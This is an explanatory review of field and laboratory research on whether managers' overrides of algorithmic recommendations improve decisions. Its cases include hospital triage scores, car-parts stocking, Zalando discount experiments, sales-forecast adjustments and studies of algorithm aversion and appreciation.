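Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines eight facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, and takes account of the patient's sex. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted in that time.

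The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients identical on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the doctors treated the two patients differently and the outcomes also differed. The doctors chose the right patient in 42 of these and the wrong one in 2. If each choice had been a coin toss, the chance of a result that good would be less than one in a billion.

Yet the doctors' decisions were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time. That rule would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. A person can therefore have useful private information and still make worse decisions than the model.

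An expert who has useful information the model lacks can still be less accurate than the model if she weighs the usual facts too inconsistently. In that case, it may be best to use her opinion as an input to the model.

The hospitals' procedures largely avoided the problem of selective labels. The hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. But an admitted patient may receive treatment they would have managed without at home, which would make the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome.

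The bank couldn't use this test on its 50 refused applicants, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid. It could test a manager's forecasts of how many applications will arrive next month, since it will learn the actual number whatever she predicts. If a model uses hundreds of inputs, few cases will be identical, but the firm can pair cases that have the same model prediction. It could also build two models, one with the manager's opinion as an input and one without, and check which predicts new cases better.

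Passing the test does not show that a manager's overrides help. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, but an emergency doctor can ask. If that is the extra information the doctors had, a hospital could record it and add it to the model. The test also can't identify which of a person's overrides were right.

### Why experience may not settle it

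In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan show mathematically that a manager may work with an algorithm for years and never find out which of them is better. In their model, a person makes a long series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, after forming her own opinion and seeing a machine's recommendation. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether it was right, and revises her opinion of it, only in cases where she decides to act.

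This can leave her convinced that poor software is good. Suppose 80% of loan applicants would repay. Good software approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Poor software approves 70% and 30%, respectively. On her own, the manager would approve 80% and 20%. Her software is poor, but she believes it is good, so she lends to exactly the people it recommends. Out of 100 applicants, it will on average approve 56 who repay and 6 who default.

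Each repaid loan is slight evidence that the software is good, because good software is about 1.3 times as likely as poor software to approve someone who will repay. Each default is stronger evidence that it is poor, because good software is only a third as likely to approve someone who won't repay. But so many loans are repaid that, after these 62 results, her odds that the software is good are more than 1,700 times as high as before. The best evidence against the software is the 24 applicants it refused who would have repaid, but she never learns that they would have.

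If the loan manager had distrusted the software from the start, she would have relied on her own opinion and lent to some applicants it rejected. Many of them would have repaid, and she would have discovered that the software was poor. Two managers with the same poor software can therefore reach opposite conclusions about it, depending on their first impressions and early luck.

When a condition is rare, a doctor may alternate endlessly between trusting and distrusting a good machine. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have a disease, and a good machine flags 9 of them along with 9 of the 90 healthy patients. A doctor who follows it will find that half of its alarms were false and will start to distrust it. A poor machine would have raised 27 false alarms, but the doctor doesn't take into account the false alarms that the good one avoided. She goes back to using her own judgment to choose patients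 for biopsy, and finds that the machine had correctly cleared many of the healthy ones. Her trust recovers, she follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats.

A manager who keeps overriding a good model may therefore be drawing a reasonable conclusion from the results she happens to see. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, makes the same point about overrides that people usually attribute to mistrust of machines.

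The argument is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people learn only from cases whose outcome they see. A careful manager could also learn from other clues, such as the software's approval rate. In the lending example, good software would approve about 74 applicants in 100 and poor software only 62. Real managers may also hear about results from colleagues or the firm's analysts.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a person who always acts on her own opinion, and only notes what the machine recommended, will eventually learn whether her judgment or the machine's is better, even though she sees no outcomes for the cases in which she doesn't act. A bank could apply this by having managers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations, then comparing the results with what the model would have advised. The bank would give up the model's help on those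 applications, and it might need a large sample to get a clear answer.

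## Which overrides help in pricing, stock and sales forecasts

Retailers can test overrides more easily than banks or courts, because a shop loses little by going without a slow-selling part for a year. Some retailers have blocked a random selection of their managers' overrides and compared the profits. Some of the results conflict, but they give a firm some idea of which overrides to allow.

### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

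Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with a US chain of car-parts shops. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car has broken down won't wait for a delivery. The chain built a tool that uses local car registrations, the weather and sales history to predict how well each part will sell in each shop, then flags parts that aren't worth their shelf space.

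According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the chain's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the parts. For 12 months, the chain followed the buyers' decisions in most shops but followed the tool in a random selection, drawn separately for each part. If the tool flagged a part in 100 shops, the chain followed the tool in about 15 and the buyer in the other 85.

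Overall, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But for parts in their growth stage (those new to the market), the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The average gain on a new part was roughly three times the average loss on an older one, but most parts were older, so the losses outweighed the gains.

The gain for new parts has stronger statistical support than the overall loss, which is not significant at the 5% level in several of the researchers' checks. The size of the gain is less certain. When the researchers trimmed the most extreme profits from the data, the gain remained clear but was less than half as large as in most of their other checks.

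The buyers probably did better on new parts because they could talk to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and order them from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers know which new parts are failing before other shops have sold many of them. Buyers told the researchers they discussed these failures with suppliers all the time.

The experiment doesn't prove that these conversations made the difference. The tool had little sales history for new parts, so its recommendations to drop them may have been poor. In that case, a rule that kept every new part might have done as well as the buyers. Either way, the chain could use a part's age to decide whether to follow the buyers or the tool, without assessing each override.

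A later experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite result. Merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that their changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with running the algorithm without those changes.

One possible reason is that the merchants corrected a prediction and left the rest of the decision to the software. For example, if a buyer hears that a brake sensor is failing early and raises its forecast from two sales a year to four, the algorithm can still calculate whether four sales justify the shelf space. A buyer who overrules the final recommendation has to judge both the sales and the space, and may misjudge the space even when she is right about the sales. But neither experiment compared the two ways of overriding, and the chains may have differed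 in other ways, such as the quality of their software.

### Discounts that managers could only deepen

Pricing software sometimes makes errors that anybody would notice. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook whose price reached $23 million because algorithms were tracking competitors' prices. A manager would catch that error, but a simple price ceiling would also prevent it. Most pricing decisions that managers override are much less clear-cut.

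Each week, software at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override these discounts. They follow fashion closely and may know that a style is going out of favour before the sales data show it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that the managers' overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

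The managers could lower a price but not raise it, so the experiments don't cover cases where a manager thought the software's price was too low. They also had to set the same discount in every country. If the software had set a coat at 10% off in Sweden and 30% off in Spain, a manager who chose 30% might be right about Spain but would discount the coat too much in Sweden. Using a single discount saved work, since an average category contains about 39,000 products, but it ignored differences between countries that the software had taken into account.

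A second group, the pricing managers, had to approve the changes. They checked only whether the overall level of discounts suited each country, and they approved or rejected products in batches that could contain thousands, so their review gave the company little protection against a bad override of an individual price.

Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by the profit margin the company's own software estimated at the manager's price, minus the margin it estimated at its own price. The software can make both estimates because it can forecast demand at either price. An override that lowers the estimated margin on a dress from €12 to €11, for example, ranks higher than one that lowers it from €12 to €4.

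The first experiment used the lowest-ranked half of the overrides, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for a random selection of these products without telling the category managers. It assigned whole clusters of related products together to limit the risk that customers would switch between similar clothes with blocked and unblocked overrides.

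Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 30%. The company sold far fewer of these products, and revenue from them fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The discounts had brought in many sales that earned little or lost money.

The 237% exaggerates the effect because it is calculated from a small base, the total profit or loss the overridden products would have made without the block. When the researchers split the sample into two halves by rank, they found that one half would have made a profit and the other a loss, which partly cancelled out. The benefit of blocking was 58% smaller for the higher-ranked half of these poor overrides, so the ranking was informative even within this group.

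In the second experiment, the company blocked overrides regardless of their rank. The experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, but managers had overridden the price for only about 7% of the product-country combinations. The table shows results for those overridden prices, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Overrides the company blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit | 95% interval for profit |
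|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking every override had no statistically significant effect on profit. Blocking the higher-ranked half reduced profit by about a third, which is good evidence that managers had improved on the software's prices in many of those cases.

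The two experiments' results differ more for the lower-ranked half. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had too little data to detect a gain from blocking these overrides. But its interval extends only to about 30%, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap between 11% and 237%. The small base in the first experiment probably explains some of it, and the two experiments also covered different countries and products. The evidence for blocking low-ranked overrides therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

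Both experiments may also have been too short to measure the full effect of blocking price cuts. Managers often cut a price because a product was overstocked, and blocking the cut left more of it in the warehouse. The experiments understate the benefit of blocking if Zalando later sold that stock at a good price, and overstate it if Zalando had to clear it at a loss.

Three of the four authors worked at Zalando, and outsiders can't check the company's data. But they found both costly overrides by the company's managers and cases in which the company would have earned less by relying on its software alone.

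The evidence on clearance pricing at Zara is harder to interpret. IESE Insight reports that in a pilot, managers who followed the software's recommendations raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. This suggests that the recommendations were useful, but it doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of pricing decisions, since blocking poor overrides at Zalando cut revenue but raised profit.

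### Screening overrides before they take effect

Zalando could act on these results by letting managers propose any discount and blocking the lowest-ranked proposals. The second experiment's figures imply that blocking the lower-ranked half would have raised profit on the overridden products by about 5%, compared with allowing them all. Those products earned about 7% of the company's profit, so the overall gain would be only about a third of 1%, and the margin of error includes zero. Most of the benefit of screening would come from keeping the good overrides that a complete ban would lose.

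The ranking relies on the software's own forecast, so it is surprising that it worked. If managers' best overrides came from facts the software lacked, its forecast should have been a poor way to identify them. Huelden and colleagues think the ranking worked because the company limits the software in case its forecast is wrong, preventing it from making very large discounts or changing a price too much in one week.

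Suppose the software predicts that a jacket would earn the most at 50% off, but its limits allow only 30% this week. A manager who chooses 50%, perhaps because she knows the style is out of fashion, is confirming that the forecast is safe to act on, not correcting it. The software would rank her override highly because it had already predicted that 50% off would earn the most. Huelden and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but if they are right, managers added value partly by knowing when to relax a safety limit.

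Screening overrides by the software's forecast can block good ones. If a manager knows that a jacket will soon be unsaleable but the software forecasts strong demand at full price, the software will rank her discount near the bottom and the screen will block it. In the first experiment, the low-ranked overrides were not profitable on average, which suggests that such cases were too rare, or the managers' judgements about them too unreliable, to make up for the bad overrides. The same screen could do more harm in a business where managers often have important information that the software lacks.

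A firm could reduce the problem by letting managers appeal against a block if they can name a specific fact the software doesn't use. It could then grant a random selection of the appeals and compare the results with those of the appeals it refused. Neither Zalando experiment tried this.

### Planners who change the sales forecast

In many firms, managers change the sales forecast that colleagues use to plan production and stock, rather than changing the price or the order directly. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies: a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer.

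Each company's software produced a forecast from past sales. Planners then reviewed it, often in a meeting with people from sales, marketing and production, and changed it if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion. The food manufacturer's planners changed 91% of their forecasts. The retailer's planners changed only about 8%, but there were four of them and they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

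The researchers measured the error in both the original and the changed forecasts by comparing them with actual sales. The table's figures come from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the paper. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme values.

| Change to the forecast | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
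|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Across the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. The planners did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Another third went in the right direction but too far.

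Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute this mostly to optimism. Planners who have just heard the marketing department describe a promotion tend to expect too much of it. They seem to be more realistic when they lower a forecast.

If the manufacturers had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the mean error over all the changed forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin put the improvement at more than 20 points, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. They don't recommend banning upward changes, because planners sometimes have good reason to expect higher sales.

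The difference between raising and lowering forecasts is probably smaller than the mean errors suggest, because percentage errors can be much larger when forecasts are too high than when they are too low. A forecast of 40 when sales are 10 has an error of 300%, while a forecast of 10 when sales are 40 has an error of 75%. The medians, which a few huge errors can't distort, show that the manufacturers' upward changes usually helped a little. Lower forecasts may also look accurate because a company that expects to sell less will stock less, which limits how much it can sell.

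Planners judged the direction better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Among the smaller half of the manufacturers' changes, 63% of the downward ones and 55% of the upward ones went in the right direction, so planners who made small upward changes did only slightly better than chance. Among the larger half, 79% of the downward changes and 74% of the upward ones went in the right direction.

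Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Planners often make small changes just to show that they have reviewed the forecast, or to explain a movement in sales that was random. A firm could save time by telling planners not to make changes below a certain size.

A minimum size alone might also encourage planners to exaggerate. A better rule would require a specific reason for each change, but there is little evidence on how well this works. In a survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes. None of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively, so the researchers couldn't check whether changes with a good reason were more accurate than others of the same size.

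At the manufacturers, the forecasts that planners left alone had a median error of 13.6%, compared with about 20% for the ones they changed, so the planners had some sense of which forecasts needed attention. But the mean error of the forecasts they left alone was 60.5%, because a minority were far too high. Using the previous period's sales as the forecast would have reduced the mean error to about 37.5%. The planners therefore missed some of the software's worst errors, even though they could have spotted them from recent sales.

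### New products and unpredictable demand

Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole's study of a car-parts retailer, described in their FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, comes closer to measuring how well managers detect errors. The retailer sells nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

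In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode a recommendation when they probably should not have. In about 10%, they accepted one that they could possibly have improved.

These figures give a rough hit rate for the managers. Out of 100 recommendations, they overrode 48. Probably 38 of those overrides were mistakes and 10 were right. The managers also missed about 10 chances to improve on the model, so about 20 recommendations needed changing and they corrected half of them, a hit rate of about 50%. They overrode 38 of the other 80, a false-alarm rate of about 48%.

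The two rates are almost equal, so the managers were about as likely to override a good recommendation as a bad one. With a hit rate of 50% and 20 wrong recommendations in 100, they would have needed a false-alarm rate below 12.5% to reduce the number of errors. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are rounded and cover one product category. Some of the 38 mistaken overrides may also have changed wrong recommendations in the wrong direction, in which case the calculation undercounts the errors the managers noticed.

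The managers did better when they had information missing from the model's historical data. FM magazine reports that their overrides improved decisions about new parts and parts with volatile demand, which fits the growth-stage result from the car-parts experiment. But the managers didn't concentrate their overrides much on these parts. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If they overrode 48% of the recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50% for the new one.

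Access to local information seems to have mattered more than experience. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* describes research in which generalists such as sales managers often made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock. Managers' tenure, seniority and competence did not affect the quality of their overrides. It depended instead on how well they could learn things from people outside the company, including the owners of independent shops. A planning specialist may know a lot about forecasting, but the model already does the forecasting.

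The evidence on volatile demand is less consistent. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert studied forecasts for about 1,888 retail products in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (2023). People improved the AI's long-term forecasts most when uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. The car-parts managers, by contrast, did better when demand was volatile.

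Both results could be right, because demand can be unpredictable for different reasons. If sales of a part jump because a manufacturer has announced a recall, someone who hears about the recall can improve the forecast. But nobody can foresee a jump that happens because a few customers needed the same part in one week, and a planner who looks for an explanation will probably make the forecast worse. A measure of volatility alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The tasks also differed, since managers at one retailer decided whether to stock a part, while people at the other predicted how much would sell.

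Findings also differ on when managers override. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on shop managers' orders, managers were more likely to follow the software when demand was hard to forecast. They deviated most when the software was most precise, which is when following it would have helped most. The researchers call this the compliance trap. The car-parts managers, by contrast, had 5.71% higher odds of overriding a recommendation when demand was volatile.

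The shop managers may have trusted their own judgment more when demand was stable because the task looked easy. But stable demand is also easy for software to forecast, so a person can add little. The managers often delayed orders the software recommended, or ordered when it recommended waiting. When they ordered when it recommended ordering, they tended to increase the quantity.

Comparing adherence between products can therefore mislead a chain. If managers follow the software 90% of the time for products with erratic sales and 70% of the time for products with steady sales, the chain might conclude that managers are correcting the software's errors on the steady products, when they are overriding its better recommendations.

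### Overrides that serve another aim

Some overrides have little to do with whether the recommendation was right. The car-parts managers were no more likely to override the model for independent shops than for shops the company owned. But 37% of their overrides for independent shops were decisions not to stock a part the model had recommended, compared with only 7% for company-owned shops.

The managers told the researchers that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. The managers tended to give the owners what they wanted, which often left a shop without a part it would probably have sold. These overrides were harmful from the retailer's point of view, but an owner might reasonably disagree, since a part that sells once in two years ties up money she could use elsewhere.

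FM magazine suggests addressing this conflict by changing the contract, for example by selling on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. That would give the owner less reason to resist the recommendation and the manager less reason to override it. More training in how the model works wouldn't remove the conflict.

At the retailer in the forecasting research, planners' upward changes doubled the mean error, and 83% of these changes were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than a prediction of the most likely sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 because that seemed a safe amount to stock.

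These changes look terrible as forecasts, but some may have been sensible stock decisions. They were still risky, because a colleague who took 550 as the expected sales might add a second safety margin. The planners had also never worked out how often it would be acceptable for the company to run out of a product. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first, then allowing separately for the cost of having too much or too little stock.

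The supermarket managers studied by van Donselaar and colleagues also had an aim that was not built into the software when they moved orders away from peak days. Their changes seem to have benefited the chain, while the car-parts managers' concessions to shop owners did not.

Zalando has built its managers' aims into the software for its sales campaigns, such as end-of-season sales. People had previously adjusted many of the discounts by hand to reach a target average, and had considered profit only indirectly. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe new software that asks managers how much long-term profit they would give up for more revenue now. The software chooses the discount that maximises

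long-term profit + *α* × campaign revenue

where managers set *α*. If they choose 0.5, the software will accept a loss of up to 50 cents in long-term profit for each extra euro of revenue during the campaign. Managers can compare the predicted results for several values before they decide. They can still intervene when something unexpected happens, but they no longer have to change thousands of prices to pursue a general aim.

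Zalando tested the new software against the old, partly manual discounts in 23 experiments across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024. Profit was about 6% higher with the new software, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%, and there was no clear change in revenue. The comparison doesn't show how much damage the manual changes had done, because the new software also used daily instead of weekly forecasts and had a different objective. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Zalando while the software was being developed.

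## How managers respond to a model they have seen fail

Private information and conflicting aims explain some overrides, but others may happen simply because a manager has seen the software make a bad mistake and no longer wants to follow it. Her later overrides may correct its errors if she has learned where it goes wrong, but if she has only come to dislike taking its advice, she will reject good and bad recommendations alike.

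Psychologists have mostly studied how willing people are to take advice. Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm rather than a person. The same person can show both, so the two are not opposites.

### Forecasters who watched the model make mistakes

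Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people at a university laboratory to act as admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each of a set of real business-school applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how each applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same outcome.

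The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own predictions for ten more applicants.

People would have earned more by choosing the model. Their errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task where online participants ranked US states by airline passenger numbers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that seeing both the model's predictions and their own lowered the share of people who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage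 points in the first admissions study and 15 in the larger airline study.

Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's predictions saw the model make smaller errors. Even these people tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen its predictions, although in the smaller airline study that difference could be due to chance. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride can't be the whole explanation.

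The loss of confidence was partly justified. In the larger airline study, people who had not seen the model's predictions expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen them expected about 15. It ranked 6 exactly right. Seeing the predictions gave people a more accurate view of the model, but it also led them to reject the model in favor of forecasts with nearly twice as much error.

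A desire for perfect predictions doesn't fully explain this choice. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen its forecasts, compared with 55% if they had. Participants also tended to think that people are better than models at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this may expect to learn from her own errors but expect the model to keep making them. That is reasonable if nobody updates the model and she does improve. In the first admissions study, people who practised with feedback had an average error of about 27 percentiles, and the average error in the paid round was about the same.

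Participants saw the outcome of every practice case, so missing outcomes don't explain these results, though they can lead a manager to distrust a good model even when she reasons sensibly. But participants had no private information, and they had to choose either the model or a person for the whole round. Most managers can override a model in individual cases.

### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 laboratory participants to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or use their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

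More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a study of 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People with the tightest limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

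A change of 2 percentiles can't correct an error of 17.5, so participants can't have accepted the model because they expected to fix its worst mistakes. They seem to have wanted some say in the result. Their forecasts improved because more of them used the model and the tight limits on changes kept their forecasts close to it.

More freedom to change a model's forecasts did not reliably improve accuracy. In the airline task, some participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, so they could have saved their changes for the forecasts that looked most doubtful. This option raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but as a group they forecast no better than people who couldn't change the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this partly to large changes that made the model's forecasts worse, and partly to poor forecasts by the people who still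 refused to use the model.

A final study followed people after they had used the model and learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts kept more confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to use it again. A firm could therefore allow small changes to keep its managers from abandoning a good model. But the same limit would frustrate a manager who has found a real fault. For example, if a school has ordered forty meals by telephone and the forecast omits them, being allowed to add only two trays would not help her much.

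### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move toward advice. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer expects to sell 200 coats, the software forecasts 300, and she settles on 230. She raised her estimate by 30 coats, and the forecast was 100 coats higher than her original estimate, so the weight she gave the forecast is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the forecast and 1 if she adopted it.

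In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Logg and colleagues told some of them that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and the others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

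The result was similar when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to advice from other people than to advice from an algorithm.

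Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 online participants. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on people's. The professionals relied little on either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm.

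This is evidence that people who forecast for a living listen less to advice in general, not that they particularly dislike algorithms. The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance of new sanctions over a cyber attack, and governments imposed them two days before the deadline. The groups differed in age and sex as well as experience. Still, managers are more like the professionals than the online participants, so a firm shouldn't assume its managers will welcome a forecast just because a computer produced it.

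### Why both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues note that their results don't contradict Dietvorst's earlier ones. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human forecaster or chose the two about equally often. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm's errors, and most of her experiments compared the algorithm's advice with other people's rather than with the participant's own judgement.

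Logg and colleagues tested how much that comparison matters by using the airline task with 403 people. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. The table shows these figures alongside the two results from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* for people who couldn't change the model.

| Task | Alternative to the model | What people knew about its errors | Chose the model |
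|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | Another participant's estimate | Nothing | 88% |
| Airline passengers | Own estimate | Nothing | 66% |
| Airline passengers | Own estimates | The average error | 47% |
| Maths scores | Own estimates | The average error | 32% |

Only the difference between 88% and 66% comes from a single randomised experiment. The drop from 66% to 47% may be because knowing about a model's errors discourages people from using it, but those figures come from two studies that also differed in other ways, such as the number of forecasts each person made.

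Part of the disagreement is about how to define algorithm appreciation and aversion. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants showed algorithm appreciation in that they gave the algorithm more weight (0.34) than the person (about 0.25). But an average of 314 estimates is so much more reliable than one person's guess that they should have given it a weight close to 1, and by that standard they also showed algorithm aversion.

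Managers usually work under the conditions that produce aversion, since they compare the model with their own judgement and see its mistakes every week. But a weight of 0.34 is not always too low for them. A buyer who knows that a supplier has cancelled a delivery may be right to ignore the software's forecast.

### Adherence is not detection

Managers may follow 70% of recommendations, but the 30% they reject may be good ones. Weight of advice has the same limitation as adherence, because an average of 0.5 could mean that a manager gives full weight to good advice and none to bad, or half weight to all advice.

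Aversion can make a manager look better at spotting wrong recommendations when she is only rejecting more of them. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If she overrides 10 at random, she will catch 2 of the wrong ones on average. If seeing the software fail then leads her to override 30 at random, she will catch 6 on average. Her hit rate has tripled from 10% to 30%, but so has her false-alarm rate, and total errors have risen from 26 to 38.

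In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested more directly whether people can judge a model's accuracy and their own. They asked 1,156 online participants to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. Most saw a model's estimate for each case, which the researchers presented in five ways.

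Afterwards, participants said how confident they were in their decisions and how accurate they thought the model was. Green and Chen compared these answers with how accurate the decisions and the model actually were. They also calculated the model's influence on each prediction, using a measure much like weight of advice, and checked whether it had more influence when its estimate was closer to what happened. The five presentations and two tasks made ten groups.

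| What Green and Chen tested | Groups where people succeeded | No clear relation | Groups where the relation was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were more confident people more accurate? | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Did people rate the model higher when it had done better on their cases? | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Did people rely more on the model's better estimates? | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The last row comes closest to measuring detection, and it shows little sign that participants could tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones. In most groups they relied on both about equally. They still predicted better with the model than without it in nearly every group, so people can benefit from a model without knowing when it is wrong.

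The test was hard, though. It scored each estimate against a single outcome, so bad luck could make a good estimate look poor. Participants also had almost no information that the model lacked, apart from defendants' race and sex, and most never learned how any case turned out. They had little basis for judging the model's accuracy. A manager who hears from customers and sees results has more information for judging a model.

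Participants who learned the outcome after each prediction predicted less accurately than people who saw the same model estimates without feedback. In the court task, they did no better than people without a model. Their predictions matched the model's 43% of the time on the first case but only about 26% of the time afterwards, and many participants began to answer 0% or 100%.

Green and Chen think the feedback led people to treat their own predictions as yes-or-no answers. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so a sensible estimate of 30% never looks exactly right. Managers could misread results in the same way if they treat every empty shelf as a failed forecast.

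The model's influence also varied with defendants' race, which the model did not use. When the model's risk estimate was higher than that of unaided people, participants who saw the estimate as a plain number gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This difference suggests that their departures from the model partly reflected their feelings about the defendants.

### Blaming the whole model for one weakness

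A manager who has seen software fail at one task has to decide what that implies about its other recommendations. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied this with 611 online participants who played farmers. The participants predicted how much water two invented crops would need, and could leave either prediction to an AI system. They had a simple rule that made them fairly accurate for one crop, but the other was much harder to predict.

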